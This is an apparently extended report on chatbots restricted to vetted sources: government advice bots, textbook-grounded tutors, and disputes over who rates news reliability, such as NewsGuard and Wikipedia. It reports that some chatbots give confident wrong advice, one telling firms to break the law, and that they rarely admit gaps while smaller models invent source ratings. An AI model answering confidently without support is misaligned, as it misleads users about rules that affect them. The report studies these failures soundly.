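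In May 2026, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes tested the GOV.UK chatbot with common tax questions. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports mixed results, with encouraging answers to some of the simpler questions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* points out that the chatbot uses general guidance and not the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority. A restricted collection can therefore be accurate and current but still too general for someone whose case falls under an exception.

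The chatbot can also leave out an important exception. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported case in which a chatbot omitted a threshold and did not ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. Such an omission is harder to catch than a refusal or an invented rule, because everything in the answer may be true and its link leads to an official page. The user could still act on a rule that does not apply to them.

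### Chatbots that almost never decline

New York City's chatbot for businesses is an early example of a public service giving confident wrong advice. Einarsson and colleagues cite an April 2024 Associated Press report that it had advised firms to break the law. The city left the chatbot running at the time. Newer models make fewer blatant errors, but unless they are restricted to vetted material, they still rarely decline to answer when they lack the information.

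The clearest evidence comes from the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes the use of open data. Its researchers and their partners used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). They tested 11 models on part of this set without giving the models any documents to consult, so the models had to answer from their training.

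Software broke each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. If a model makes *M* claims, the reference answer has *K* facts, and *S* of the model's claims have support, then:

precision = *S* ÷ *M*

recall = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer on a benefit contains 10 facts, and a model makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.90, which gives a score of 0.82. Leaving facts out and adding unsupported claims both lower the score.

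The average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but scores varied widely between answers. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of only 0.81, so most of its answers scored very well and a minority scored very badly. Users would have had little warning of a bad answer, because no model declined more than 1.6% of the questions, whether or not the prompt included sample answers. For several models the rate was below 0.67%, roughly the rate at which the software misclassified real answers as refusals.

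The scores depend on checks by a small language model, which may have been lenient. The tested models made on average between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference answers contained, yet the checker found support for most of them in reference texts that averaged only about 500 characters. The refusal rates are more reliable because they do not depend on this checker.

These rates contrast sharply with the Icelandic results. Gemini 3 Flash declined 0.8% of the British questions, while Evrópuvefur's chatbot, which also runs on Gemini models, said that its material was insufficient in 70% of its archive answers. The questions and languages differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Unlike the models in the British test, the chatbot in archive mode had a defined collection to check the question against and an instruction to say when the collection fell short.

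A low refusal rate becomes a fault when some answers are badly wrong. Every question in the British test had an answer on GOV.UK, so a model that knew them all would have no reason to decline. The Open Data Institute argues that for questions about government services, no advice is better than bad advice. This is most convincing when the user can turn to another source, such as a telephone line or an official page. But if a public chatbot declines to answer, the user may instead ask a general-purpose one that almost never declines.

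### Getting more coverage without losing the vetting

A service can use both an archive and the open web. For several web answers, reviewers noticed that Evrópuvefur had a better article than the page the chatbot cited, for example on the Maastricht criteria, the conditions for adopting the euro. The researchers had left the archive off the trusted list to test outside sources. They suggest adding it in production so that the chatbot can use vetted articles in its web answers.

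The list steered the model so weakly that adding one more domain to it may have little effect. The service would probably get better results by searching the archive first, putting any matching articles directly in the prompt, and turning to the web only for what they do not cover. The chatbot could then tell the reader which parts of the answer came from vetted articles and which did not. Nobody has yet tested this arrangement at Evrópuvefur.

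Einarsson and colleagues also propose having a second model check each cited page against written criteria before the user sees the answer. This would make every answer more expensive, but human reviewers cannot keep up with live questions. The university paid its reviewers about €10.45 per answer, or roughly €5,800 for all 551 evaluations, which is affordable for a test before launch but not for every question the public asks.

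Checking sources one at a time, whether by a person or a model, can also miss that an answer is one-sided as a whole. For example, a chatbot could answer a question about fishing rights from three accurate articles that all argue for joining the EU, and each article would pass the check. The Icelandic reviewers had no criterion for balance, and the researchers recommend adding one.

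## What do source-restricted chatbots do for learning?

Schools and universities also build chatbots that answer from approved documents, and these can have the same gaps in coverage as Evrópuvefur's archive. An accurate answer is enough for a citizen who asks for a registration deadline, but a pupil who gets the right answer to a homework question may learn nothing from it.

### Tying a tutor to course material

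An early case is Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant that Georgia Tech introduced in 2016 for its online master's degree in computer science. According to *AI-Powered Learning* (2020), the first version answered routine questions on a class forum using a library of questions and answers from previous semesters. A later version used the course syllabus instead. *Agent Smith* (2021) explains how a teacher could get a copy of the assistant for a new course by submitting the course's documents. The version described in *Jill Watson* (2024) runs on ChatGPT.

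Other tools let the user choose the documents. *NotebookLM as a Socratic physics tutor* (2025) describes a teacher loading course files into NotebookLM, a Google product, so that students can ask the chatbot about them. The paper offers a design and some first observations, not a trial. When students load their own files, the material may be unvetted.

A curriculum content store is a shared collection of approved teaching material that several tools can use. The British government announced one in August 2024, pooling curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil work for companies that build AI tools for teachers. Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lessons for schools in England, has its own lesson-planning assistant, Aila. Urquhart says in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards* that Oak refines Aila in response to classroom feedback. With a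 lesson-planning tool, a teacher can catch a mistake before pupils see it. A shared store means schools don't each have to check the same material, but an error in it can reach every tool that uses it.

### How a textbook tutor answers a question

*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) describes MuDoC, a tutor that answers from 447 pages of an open biology textbook. Georgia Tech has since built MuDoC into Jill Watson.

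Before anyone asks a question, software separates the book's text from its figures and joins the text into overlapping chunks of at least 8,000 characters. A small language model then summarises each chunk and describes each figure. The system stores these summaries and descriptions for searching.

When a student types a question, the main model, GPT-4.1, writes notes on what the student probably means, including any typing errors or misconceptions. It then chooses one of four actions: a quick search for the top three passages, a fuller search for up to ten passages and five images, a request for clarification, or a final answer. After a search, the model reviews the results and chooses again, so one answer may take several searches.

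The search ranks text by a weighted sum of two scores:

score = 0.75 × similarity of meaning + 0.25 × keyword match

Suppose one passage scores 0.8 for meaning and 0.2 for keywords, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. The first ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.65 against 0.60. For images, the developers reversed the weights because figure descriptions consist largely of technical terms that students are likely to type.

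The model puts a code beside each claim in its answer, and software turns the codes into links. Clicking a link opens the textbook at the right page and highlights the passage for a few seconds, which makes checking a claim much quicker than with a list of references at the end. However, the model is not fully restricted to the textbook, because it can still skip the search and answer from its training.

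### A trial with one textbook and three tools

Taneja and colleagues tested MuDoC against two simpler tools that used the same book. TexDoC was the same chatbot without images. DocSearch was a search box that highlighted relevant passages and figures but wrote no answers. The 124 participants were US adults with a biology major, recruited online. They watched a 15-minute video on meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm), studied with their assigned tool for 15 to 25 minutes, and then took a ten-question test. The three groups had scored almost the same on average on an earlier, broader test.

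| Tool | Final test score out of 10 | Questions or searches | Edits to notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuDoC (text and images) | 7.24 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| TexDoC (text only) | 6.55 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| DocSearch (no written answers) | 6.77 | 5.3 | 11.4 |

Only the difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant. Seven of the ten questions involved images, which favoured the chatbot that displayed them. Participants found the text-only chatbot more engaging and easier to use than the search box, yet they scored no higher with it. Taneja and colleagues suggest that an easy conversation can make people feel they understand more than they do. The search group took more notes, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

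Since everyone used the same textbook, the trial cannot show whether vetted sources help people learn. The same limit applies to *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), a randomised comparison of Google's Learn Your Way with an ordinary PDF reader. The Learn Your Way group scored higher immediately and three days later, but the difference between the two tools was how they presented the material.

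### No trial isolates the effect of the sources

No controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of restricting a chatbot tutor's sources. Such a trial would compare two versions of a chatbot with the same model and teaching instructions, one limited to course documents and the other free to search the web. It would later test the students without help.

*Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning Computer Science Principles* (Frazier, Damevski and Pollock, 2026) comes closest to testing how restricting a chatbot's sources affects learning. In the study, 45 US high-school students used ChatGPT, Google search and a curriculum-based chatbot called Aida for tasks on computing topics. Aida picks from responses the researchers prepared from two published curricula, and steers students back to the task when they ask unrelated questions.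 But it also asks guiding questions and cannot compose new explanations, so a difference in results between Aida and ChatGPT would not show what the sources contributed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date.

Studies of course-grounded tutors in real classes have a similar problem isolating the cause of any learning gains. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) cites work by Thway and colleagues in which a chatbot grounded in course documents improved learning in a materials science course. The documents, the chat format and the tutor's constant availability could each have contributed. *Generalizing a Highly Configurable Analytics Pipeline to Replicate and Support Educational Research* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgia Tech compared the final scores of students who did and did not use the tutor Jill Watson. Students chose whether to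 use it, and keener students may have been more likely to do so.

People have learned well from chatbots whose sources were not restricted. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a trial in which medical students at Jinan University revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT-4 or ordinary internet resources. On a 214-question exam taken without help, the ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher, which puts its average member ahead of roughly 66% of the other group. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors that researchers built with just two prompts produced learning gains equivalent to those from human tutors on material for the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

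What a model learned in training may be accurate enough for teaching widely covered subjects. Restricting a chatbot's sources probably matters more for things that depend on the course, such as deadlines, notation or what the exam leaves out. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* treats grounding as a way to protect learning from invented or off-curriculum answers, not as an end in itself.

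Designers can also have people check an AI tutor's messages instead of restricting its sources. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Human tutors reviewed every message the AI drafted and approved 76.4% unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. Pupils did at least as well with this arrangement as with human tutors alone. The trial does not show how pupils would do if the AI taught alone, because the approval rate measures the quality of the messages and the pupils' results came from supervised tutoring.

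Short-term results can also mislead. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites experiments by Roediger and Karpicke in which people who reread a text did better on an immediate test, but people who practised recalling it remembered more later. A tutor that gives clear, accurate answers might have the same effect as rereading. Heavy use doesn't prove that students are learning either. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), students sent a course-grounded assistant an average of 43.9 queries each over seven weeks, mostly around assessments. They may have been using it to revise or to get coursework done.

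### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A wrong answer does less damage if the pupil can tell it needs checking. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice affects this kind of caution. The 3,132 participants came from an online research platform and were not a student sample, and the experiments did not measure learning.

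Each participant answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the AI model they used almost always got them wrong. In the last two experiments, the advice appeared either on request or automatically. Some participants also gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

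| AI advice | Money at stake | Declined to answer: without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatic | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Automatic | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the first row, people without AI answered about four of the six questions and got 1.7 right on average. People with AI answered nearly all six and got 0.7 right. An earlier experiment in the series also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

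Following bad advice leads to wrong answers, so the drop in accuracy is largely a product of the design and does not show how accurate people are with AI in general. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but its meaning is open to dispute. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. However, a participant who had found chatbots useful before had no obvious way of knowing that this one was bad at film details. The paper's stronger evidence is that people without AI gave more correct answers, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers that participants would have given on their own.

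The researchers did not test advice that is usually correct, which is what a good course tutor would give. Their AI also answered every question, whereas Evrópuvefur's chatbot, in archive mode, often replied that it did not have enough material. A tutor that admits such gaps might make pupils more willing to admit their own, but the experiments did not test this. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Capraro is particularly worried about children, who are growing up with these systems before they have learned to think critically.

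### Google's AI answers for children

Many children already get AI answers from an ordinary search. In July 2026, the US nonprofit Common Sense Media published *Google Search*, an assessment that gave Google's AI search features the nonprofit's lowest rating, "unacceptable". Testers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old to try AI Overview, the summary above the search results, and AI Mode, a conversational version. The rating depends heavily on how the features responded to children in crisis, but several tests concern sources and schoolwork.

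Of the more than 2,100 citations the testers examined, about 30% were to government agencies, universities or peer-reviewed research, and 29% were to user-generated platforms such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube. The features displayed all the citations in the same format. User-generated platforms can still host good material, such as a university lecture on YouTube.

On factual questions with known answers, AI Mode was right 90% to 100% of the time and AI Overview 85% to 90%. When a question assumed something false, such as a Senate vote that never took place, AI Mode rejected the assumption about 80% of the time and AI Overview about half the time. When testers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the answers differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. Two pupils could therefore get different accounts of the same event, and their teacher might not know what either had read.

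AI Mode also completed all 180 homework assignments the testers gave it, including maths problems and essays. No pupils took part, so the assessment did not measure how using AI Mode affects learning. The Next Web reports that Google called the testing "narrow and ambiguous". The testers used consumer accounts, not school ones, but Google confirmed that the AI features are the same for all users.

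### Protecting pupils or training their judgment

The case for restricting sources is strongest for beginners, because judging a source usually requires some knowledge of the subject. Common Sense Media adds that the ability to weigh conflicting information develops gradually through adolescence, so a product should not rely on a nine-year-old to do this. Sources also need to suit the reader, since an accurate page written for engineers may be useless to a 14-year-old. According to Frazier and colleagues, the main obstacle for pupils who search the web is finding material that fits the task and their background.

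Schools have always restricted sources by teaching from approved textbooks. But pupils also used to search libraries and websites themselves, and a chatbot can replace that searching as well as the textbook.

The case against restriction is that it protects pupils only while they use the restricted tool. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 75% of American teens and tweens used AI answers in search results. A pupil who has only seen approved sources has had no practice in noticing, for example, that what looks like a local newspaper is really a campaign site. Teachers could once point to clues such as a web address or a badly designed page, but an AI answer hides most of these. The Next Web objects that Google's design replaces searching with receiving an answer, and a chatbot restricted to course materials does the same, though it uses better documents.

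Both arguments can be right, because learning biology and learning to judge sources are different tasks. A pupil who knows nothing about cell division will struggle to do both at once. It therefore seems sensible to teach a subject from vetted material first, and have pupils practise judging sources on it once they know enough to notice mistakes.

A chatbot could support learning by showing sources that disagree. Common Sense Media ran 36 queries about Rosalind Franklin's part in discovering the structure of DNA. Most answers correctly described her X-ray work, but only one mentioned systemic reasons why she did not receive credit. After a class has studied DNA from a textbook, the chatbot could present two accounts that disagree about why Franklin did not receive credit and ask pupils what evidence each one offers, before giving its own summary.

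In a simpler exercise, the chatbot makes a claim with a link to one source, and the pupil opens the passage and decides whether it supports the claim. MuDoC's highlighted passages would make this quick. Some claims should be deliberately unsupported, or pupils will learn to say yes without reading.

These exercises take up lesson time, and presenting an accurate textbook and a crank's website as equals could leave a beginner more confused. The conflicts a teacher chooses may also be easier to resolve than those pupils meet elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues give one reason to expect a benefit: conflicting search results can make people pause where a single AI answer does not. But they did not test this, and none of the trials described here compared pupils who did such exercises with those who did not.

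### What official guidance asks for

England has detailed guidance on learners' reliance on AI, but very little on the sources AI tools use. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated on 19 January 2026, is mainly for companies that sell AI tools to schools and colleges. Under these standards, tools for learners should not give final answers or full solutions by default. They should start with hints, ask learners to try the problem themselves, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also track when learners hand their thinking over to the system, for example by pasting text into an answer box, and report this to teachers. Google's AI Mode would not meet these standards if learners used it for homework.

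Under the standards, suppliers should also ensure that products do not express "absolute, or unjustified confidence", which is directly relevant to the problem Marcoccia and colleagues studied. Products should avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, so a tutor called Jill Watson would probably have to be renamed for use in English schools.

The standards don't explicitly require a tool to cite its sources or use vetted ones. The section on filtering covers harmful and inappropriate content, not unreliable pages. The closest they come is the suggested wording "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data", which is meant to keep a tool from sounding human. A tutoring chatbot could probably follow the rules on hints and offloading while taking its facts from a forum.

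The standards may soon matter more. Lucas (2026) reports that the department is consulting on a government-run certification scheme for educational technology, which would focus on whether products meet safety requirements (*Ed tech certification scheme*). Ministers may legally require companies to participate if few join. A week after that report, the education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his department's standards, which list personal tutors and chatbots among the educational uses that a supplier can declare.

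## Who decides which sources count as reliable?

An approved textbook, a list of allowed sites and a table of reliability priors all depend on somebody's earlier judgment about which sources are good. People faced this problem before chatbots. For example, a juror who isn't an engineer may have to decide which of two engineers to believe about why a bridge fell. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert more than another. He was writing about people, but his answer also applies to websites and documents.

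### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the premises are true. They can still help indirectly, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who answers none. But Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can also sound quick and sure.

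Agreement is useful only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with conditional probabilities. Let *H* be a claim and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The strength of their joint evidence is:

[P(X believes *H* | *H* true) ÷ P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* true) ÷ P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* false)]

Suppose X believes 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones, so the first bracket is 4. A novice who began at even odds should then be 80% confident. If Y is equally reliable and fully independent, the second bracket is also 4, the product is 16, and confidence rises to about 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, the second bracket is 1 and confidence stays at 80%, however many followers like Y there are. Confidence also stays at 80% if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided Y is no more likely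 to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Credentials and ratings also partly reflect agreement, since certifiers approve people who share their methods and basic beliefs. A novice who relies on both a consensus and the credentials of those who hold it may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

Evidence about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the studies funded by drug companies. Outsiders find it much harder to detect a bias shared by a whole field.

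Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that someone who can't judge an expert's present claim may still be able to judge earlier ones, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices can't settle the disputed question for themselves, but proposes abandoning Goldman's version of the novice/expert problem. A chatbot's designer can't abandon it as easily, because the chatbot has to retrieve some sources.

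### The evidence on one disputed source

Consortium News is a left-leaning American website that has described the fall of Ukraine's government in 2014 as a US-backed coup. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, treated that claim as false and gave the site a low score. Should a chatbot use the site to answer a question about Ukraine?

The site's credentials are mixed. Its founder, Robert Parry, was an award-winning Associated Press reporter who helped uncover the Iran-Contra affair in the 1980s, which also gives the site a good early track record. But Parry died in 2018, so his work is weak evidence about what the site publishes now. NewsGuard, a third party, gives the site a low rating, which counts against it.

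Most Western news organisations describe the events of 2014 as a popular uprising. That counts against Consortium News, but by less than the number of outlets suggests, because many of them rely on the same few agencies. Websites that call it a coup also copy from one another. Both parties have interests that may affect their judgement. Consortium News has a strong political outlook, and NewsGuard has sold data on false claims to the US Defense Department, a relationship that Consortium News later raised in court.

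Track record would be the natural way to break the tie, but it is most limited where it is most needed, because claims about secret government action may be impossible to check until archives open decades later. A sensible designer might therefore use the site as evidence of what critics of US policy argue and look elsewhere for the facts, a distinction that a single score for the whole website can't express.

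### Institutions and developers

An institution that runs a chatbot can choose the sources itself, as a school chooses textbooks, but in practice it often uses a selection made by someone else. Evrópuvefur, for example, took its list of trusted domains from an outside fact-checking project, which Einarsson and colleagues describe as partly assisted by a language model. They are wary of restricting sources at all, because a public body that curates information can limit citizens' access to it.

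AI developers decide which sources count as reliable for users who keep the default settings. They do this partly by licensing content from publishers. Under a deal announced in December 2023, OpenAI pays Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Politico and Business Insider. ChatGPT can summarise the publisher's articles, including some behind a paywall, and link to them. Many other large publishers have since signed similar deals.

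A licence gives a chatbot legal access to good journalism that it might otherwise miss. But developers may sign a publisher for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as the size of its archive or the risk that it will sue. A small, careful local paper may never get an offer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a licence raises a publisher's rank in ordinary answers, and in the Tow Center's test, a licence did not guarantee a correct citation.

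### A rating company

NewsGuard rates the reliability of websites and sells the ratings. Its journalists give each site a score from 0 to 100 based on nine criteria, each worth a fixed number of points, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a court filing. The criteria include whether the site repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Senior staff check every score, publishers can respond before publication, and a "Nutrition Label" gives the reasons for the score.

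The ratings reach chatbot users through AI developers and through a browser extension. Since 2023, NewsGuard has offered developers its data in machine-readable form. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its paid browser extension would show a score beside each source cited in ChatGPT and Gemini. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed TASS's score of 15 and a warning to use "maximum caution". The extension adds this warning after the chatbot has written its answer, so the answer still depends on TASS.

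The third way is the company's own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which it launched on 23 June 2026 (Battelle, 2026, *How Can You Trust the News?*). The chatbot answers only from the about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard rates as generally reliable. In September, NewsGuard expanded it to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*). NewsGuard shares revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites.

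NewsGuard therefore rates the sources, selects which ones to use and publishes the answer. If it gave a large, popular newspaper a low score, its own product would lose that newspaper's reporting. Nothing suggests that this has changed a rating, but the company now has the kind of interest that Goldman tells novices to look for.

A points-based score can also mix reliability with other virtues. Suppose 25 of the 100 points are for naming owners, editors and advertisers, which helps readers judge a source but doesn't make it accurate. A state newspaper could earn all 25 while printing only what its government wants, and an accurate site run by anonymous volunteers under a dictatorship would lose them.

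### An open community

Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide in public. Under their guideline, sources should be published and have a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, though reliability depends on the context. When editors keep arguing about the same source, they record the outcome on the public "perennial sources" list, with links to the discussions. The main categories run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should normally not cite the source. Editors deprecated the Daily Mail in 2017.

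Some entries rate an outlet separately by subject. For example, editors have rated Fox News lower for politics and science than for its other reporting. Separate ratings describe an outlet's reliability more accurately than a single score. Anyone can read the arguments behind the ratings and, in principle, reopen them.

The editors are self-selected, so a discussion among a few dozen volunteers, many of whom read the same newspapers, may contain fewer independent judgments than votes. The list also covers only sources that people have argued about, so a source's absence from it means little. And editors have to apply the rules by hand, which is how citations to the Pravda network got into Wikipedia.

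### The state

China gives its authorities a large role in choosing sources. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and developers to use training data from lawful sources. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers should sample each source before collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The standard's definition of harmful material includes incitement to subvert the political system.

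The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a list of news outlets whose stories other websites and apps may republish. The 2021 edition included 1,358 outlets and dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigative reporting. The regulator wrote the list for news services, not specifically for chatbots, but it shows that state vetting can test political acceptability at least as much as truth.

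State involvement can be narrower than in China, where the rules apply to every public chatbot. GOV.UK Chat answers only from government pages, but it is a single service about the government's own rules, and users who doubt it can ask elsewhere.

### Models as raters

A developer could avoid relying on any of these bodies by having a language model rate sources. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate news outlets. The models' ratings agreed more with one another (an average correlation of 0.79) than with those of human experts (0.50), on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

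Goldman's point about followers applies here. Nine models that learned from much the same text don't give independent answers, so their agreement provides little more evidence than one model's answer.

All nine models showed a liberal bias by default. When the researchers told a model to take the role of a Democrat or a Republican, its ratings shifted strongly in favour of that side's outlets. The larger models more often answered that they lacked enough information about an outlet, while the smaller ones tended to give a made-up rating. The bias was measured relative to the experts, so if the experts themselves lean one way, the models' true bias differs from the measured figure. The models are also older than those in use in late 2026.

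Models may do better when they assess the evidence for a particular claim than when they grade an outlet from its name. In NPR and NewsGuard's test of chatbots on foreign propaganda, the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. ChatGPT's answer included a note that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and accounts linked to it. A site-level rating would not have flagged the figures if an otherwise reliable newspaper had repeated them.

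### Does an approved list give someone too much power?

The main objection to approved lists is that they concentrate editorial power. Readers may still find a source that one newspaper's editor wrongly ignores in another paper, but if several chatbots use the same list, one mistake affects all their users, who cannot tell what is missing.

Small, new or unpopular sources are most at risk of being judged unreliable, and some of them are right. In 2002, reporters at the Knight Ridder newspaper group questioned the US government's claims about Iraqi weapons while larger newspapers repeated them. Knight Ridder was respectable enough that any list of approved publishers would have included it, but software that scored sources by how much they agreed with others would have marked it down. A list would do more harm to a dissenter with no established name, such as a local blogger who is first to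 report polluted water. Goldman mentions a related worry from feminist philosophers, that a field which excludes certain viewpoints may fail to collect the evidence that would show it is wrong.

The usual reply is that a chatbot without a list of reliable sources still selects among sources. Ranking pages by similarity favours those worded most like the question, and ranking by links favours sites that are already prominent. The one-man site Ballot Brief reached many ChatGPT and Copilot users in 2026, although nobody at OpenAI or Microsoft had decided that it was a good source. A designer who adopts such a ranking also makes an editorial choice, but gives no reasons that a publisher could dispute.

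This reply is right that nobody can avoid choosing, but the two kinds of choice are not equal. A page that is too dissimilar to one question to be retrieved may be retrieved for the next, whereas a site missing from a closed list is always excluded. The power of a list depends on how strictly the chatbot enforces it and how many other chatbots use the same one. A school that restricts its biology tutoring chatbot to one textbook excludes thousands of good sources but harms almost nobody, because pupils can find them elsewhere. The same restriction in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be serious.

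Einarsson and colleagues suggest distinguishing sources of opinion from sources of fact, which answers part of the objection. Partisan and alternative outlets mainly express positions, which is a legitimate part of public debate, but they lack the editorial checks that a source of facts should have. A chatbot could therefore still cite them for opinions, as in the case of Consortium News.

### The American dispute over NewsGuard

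In the United States, this argument has reached the courts. Conservative critics say that NewsGuard presents political judgments as neutral standards. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, extends the complaint to chatbots, objecting that a company that licenses its ratings to AI developers has rated Chinese propaganda above many American news sources.

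NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that some right-leaning outlets outscore comparable left-leaning ones. In its complaint, it cites the higher scores of Fox News over MSNBC, the Washington Examiner over the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller over Daily Kos. It adds that the left criticises it too. Consortium News sued it for defamation in 2023, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2025, ruling that the ratings were protected opinion.

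Neither side's figures show whether the ratings are biased. A 25-point gap could reflect bias, a real difference in accuracy, or the choice of outlets to compare, and three hand-picked pairs can't rule out a general lean. A better test would count factual errors in a random sample of articles from each outlet and check whether left- and right-leaning outlets with the same error rate received the same score.

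The legal fight is about advertising. Brands use NewsGuard's ratings to avoid advertising on unreliable sites, and in May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded the company's records back to 2018. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Ferguson argues that the law bars competing advertisers and advertising agencies from agreeing to boycott publishers, and that shared lists of "unsafe" sites could be the means of doing so. He denies that the demand was retaliation for what NewsGuard had published, noting that the inquiry had 17 such demands outstanding and that the others went to organisations that had not published the same material.

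NewsGuard sued in February 2026, claiming that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions. By then it had handed over more than 41,000 pages. NewsGuard cites statements Ferguson made before he became chairman, including one in November 2024 that the company had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media.

In April 2026, the FTC and eight states accused the agencies Dentsu, Publicis and WPP of collusion. Under the proposed settlements, described in MediaPost's *FTC Targets Brand Safety*, the agencies could not direct advertising according to journalistic standards set by a third party, and could use lists of publishers only if a client had expressly ordered them. NewsGuard told MediaPost that it did not work with those agencies. The FTC has since obtained a similar order against Havas, so all six of the largest agencies are now bound.

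A ban on collusion would stop agencies from agreeing on a common list. These terms also stop a single agency from adopting an outside rater's standards on its own initiative, which supports NewsGuard's claim that the government objects to the ratings themselves. However, any advertiser can still ask for the ratings. The orders do not bind AI companies, but they may weaken a business that supplies those companies with ratings.

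The FTC withdrew its demand for records on 16 April 2026, saying that the settlements had made it unnecessary. A judge then refused to block the agency's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but did not decide whether the ratings are biased (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). NewsGuard appealed to the D.C. Circuit. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*), and they appear not to have ruled by early December. In October 2025, the same court had declined to lift an order blocking a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

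A similar dispute concerns the chatbots themselves. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Supporters can cite measured leanings, such as those Yang and Menczer found, and argue that a government may specify what it buys. Critics answer that officials would then decide what counts as neutral, and that companies wanting contracts would adjust their products to please them. A developer that favoured reliable sources could have trouble meeting the neutrality requirement, because if one party's outlets were less accurate in some period, its chatbot would use them less and look biased.

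### Four proposed remedies

**Published criteria** let outsiders see why a source passed or failed, and notice if a scheme gives too many points for disclosure, for example. Publishers can also use them to improve, and NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 sites have changed their practices after dealing with it. But some criteria are much easier to meet than others. A propaganda site can add a page naming its editor in an afternoon, so criteria that anyone can game should carry few points.

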